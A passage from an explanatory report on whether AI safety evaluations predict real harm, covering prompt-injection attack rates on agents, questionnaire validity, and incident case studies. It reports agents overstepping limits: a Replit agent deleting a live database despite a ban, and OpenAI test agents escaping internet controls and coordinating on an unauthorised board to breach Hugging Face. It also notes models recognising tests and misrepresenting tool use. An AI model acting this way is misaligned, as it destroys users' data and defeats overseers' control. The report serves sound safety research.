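| GPT-6 Astra | 0.758 | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.389 | 42% |

Attacks on Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded seven times as often as attacks on Opus 5, but a client who saw only the finished work could not have told the two models apart. Across all 12 models, the quality of the work barely predicted resistance to attack (rank correlation of about −0.1).

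GPT-6 Astra resisted every attack that relied on instructions planted in the workspace. But when the user asked it to run a script that an attacker had secretly replaced or supplied, the attack succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. An organisation that tested only planted instructions would have concluded that Astra was safe.

Yang and colleagues also recorded whether the agent ever read the planted instructions. Opus 5 read them in 83% of the relevant tests and rarely obeyed them. Luna read them in only 33%, so some of its apparent resistance came from never opening the file. An agent whose next version reads more files could become less safe even if it responds to attacks the same way.

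Agents were also more careful about sending information outside the organisation than sharing it inside. They often refused to email a secret to an outsider but put it in a shared folder where an unauthorised colleague could read it.

These results measure unauthorised actions, not losses. The workplaces and secrets were artificial, and the researchers designed the attacks to succeed, so the rates can't show how often a real company would suffer such an attack. The 180 tests per model came from only 15 original tasks, and each model attempted each test once. The difference between 8% and 58% is unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller differences may be.

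### Questionnaires and behaviour

Many safety tests describe a situation, ask the model what it would do or which action is right, and score the answer. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, March 2026) argues that these answers are unlikely to represent how an agent built on the same model would act.

The argument rests on four differences between giving a model a questionnaire and running it as an agent. First, the inputs differ. A questionnaire might tell a model that its company plans to replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent would find the same news in an email, among lunch plans, chat messages and a fire safety policy, and nobody would point out that it faced a moral choice. Second, a questionnaire usually offers a few set answers, while an agent can run code or send messages. Third, an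 agent sees the results of its actions and responds to them. Fourth, the software around the model changes how it plans and remembers.

When psychologists ask people how outgoing they are, they check the answers against how those people behave. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that safety questionnaires need similar checks. They call their evidence preliminary and accept that it's still an open question whether the answers predict how agents behave. Their criticism doesn't apply to questionnaires that test only whether a model knows what people consider right.

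Some games in the marginal-risk method are closer to a questionnaire than to a test of what a system does with access to files or payments. A persuasion duel, for example, scores changes in what a system states.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database, although the user had told it not to make changes without permission. Rabanser and colleagues cite the incident as an example of the gap between benchmark results and reliability in use. The user, the technology investor Jason Lemkin, was trying out the product and described the deletion publicly. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

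None of the usual predictability measures would clearly have given a warning, because an agent could write almost the same code on every run and still delete a database once in several thousand sessions. A coding ability score would not have helped either. The best candidate is to test many times, on a copy of a live database, whether the agent obeys a ban on changes.

That suggestion depends heavily on hindsight, because before the incident a tester would have had to pick this ban from a long list of things an agent should not do. It's also unclear how often such deletions happened, because nobody has published the number of sessions in which the agent had the same access and did no damage.

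The risk was clear without a test score because the agent could change a live database, where a single mistake could destroy real data. This matches the view that more ability and access increase the potential for harm, and Masad's remedy was to limit the agent's access.

### The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face

A year later, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity abilities of several models with some safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable, unreleased research model.

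OpenAI asked outside investigators to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and the company limited their work to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Most of what is known about the earlier weeks therefore comes from OpenAI.

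A high capability score could have been a warning here, because these tests measured the skills the agents used to escape. But the score alone would not have shown whether they would try. A contest between two systems would probably not have revealed the danger either, since the agents did damage by cooperating.

The agents' earlier actions gave the clearest warnings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the Hugging Face breach.

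Some of this is also hindsight, because investigators knew which events to look for in the records. A company that runs many agents may see a lot of odd behaviour that leads to no harm. But leaving a test environment is much closer to the eventual harm than an unusual score is, so hindsight explains less here than it does in the Replit case. OpenAI claims in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident. If so, the test conditions were more dangerous in this respect than ordinary use.

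Both incidents also involved a kind of damage that may have no equivalent in the process an AI system replaces. The marginal-risk method assumes that such damage will not overwhelm existing safeguards.

### Whether scores before release predict harm afterwards

Two incidents are too few to show how well any measure predicts harm. Testing that would require a study that recorded the scores of many systems before release and then counted the harm each one caused. A brief search of research preprints in October 2026 found no such study, though a wider one might. The review of 791 measures also found no measurement of a component that researchers had traced to harm. The central assumption behind label-free evaluation, that better scores mean less harm, therefore appears largely untested.

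The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites models that made more errors in use than others with similar benchmark scores.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI ran the closest test in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. An automated judge then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned content or deceiving the user about a tool. After the new model's release, the researchers used the same judge on its real conversations and compared the rates.

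The evaluation covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time across all categories. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, covers only banned content. On those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%, barely better than chance. One possible reason is that a new model can improve on the test's prompts without improving in ordinary conversations.

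The simulation was less accurate at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were closer than an assumption of no change in only 11 of 20 categories, and they had no overall advantage on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. Its worst prediction was for how often the model used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real software.

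The models may also have behaved differently because they could recognise the standard tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of the standard tests as tests, but mislabelled only about 5% of real conversations as tests.

An organisation that scores applications could similarly run a new model on last month's documents to learn how often it does things that a judge can recognise as wrong. But the study measured misbehaviour, not harm, and it used the same judge before and after release. If the judge missed a kind of deception both times, the prediction would still look accurate. A disaster that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

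*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that compares a new product with 2,034 past AI incidents and suggests which ones could happen again. A language model preferred the tool's suggestions to those of a simpler method in 86% of comparisons, and the result held for products that appeared later. But the researchers did not check whether those products later had the suggested incidents, so the study can't show whether the tool predicts them. The tool may still help a team think of risks it had overlooked.

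A direct study of scores and harm would be hard to run because serious incidents are rare. If 1% of systems with good scores and 2% of systems with bad scores caused a serious incident within a year, researchers would need about 2,300 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need data on incidents and on how heavily people used each system, which many companies don't publish.

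Release decisions can also hide a link between scores and harm. If companies withhold the systems with the worst scores or give them stronger safeguards, those systems may cause little harm, and the scores will seem not to predict harm. This is the selective labels problem again, since nobody sees what the withheld systems would have done. Schultzberg's solution of randomly testing some decisions works for headlines, but no responsible company would release a system it believed to be dangerous just to check its test. Researchers could instead study near misses, such as an agent leaving its test environment without reaching anyone else's systems. Near misses are more common than disasters, but they are also proxies, and researchers would still have to show that fewer of them mean less harm.
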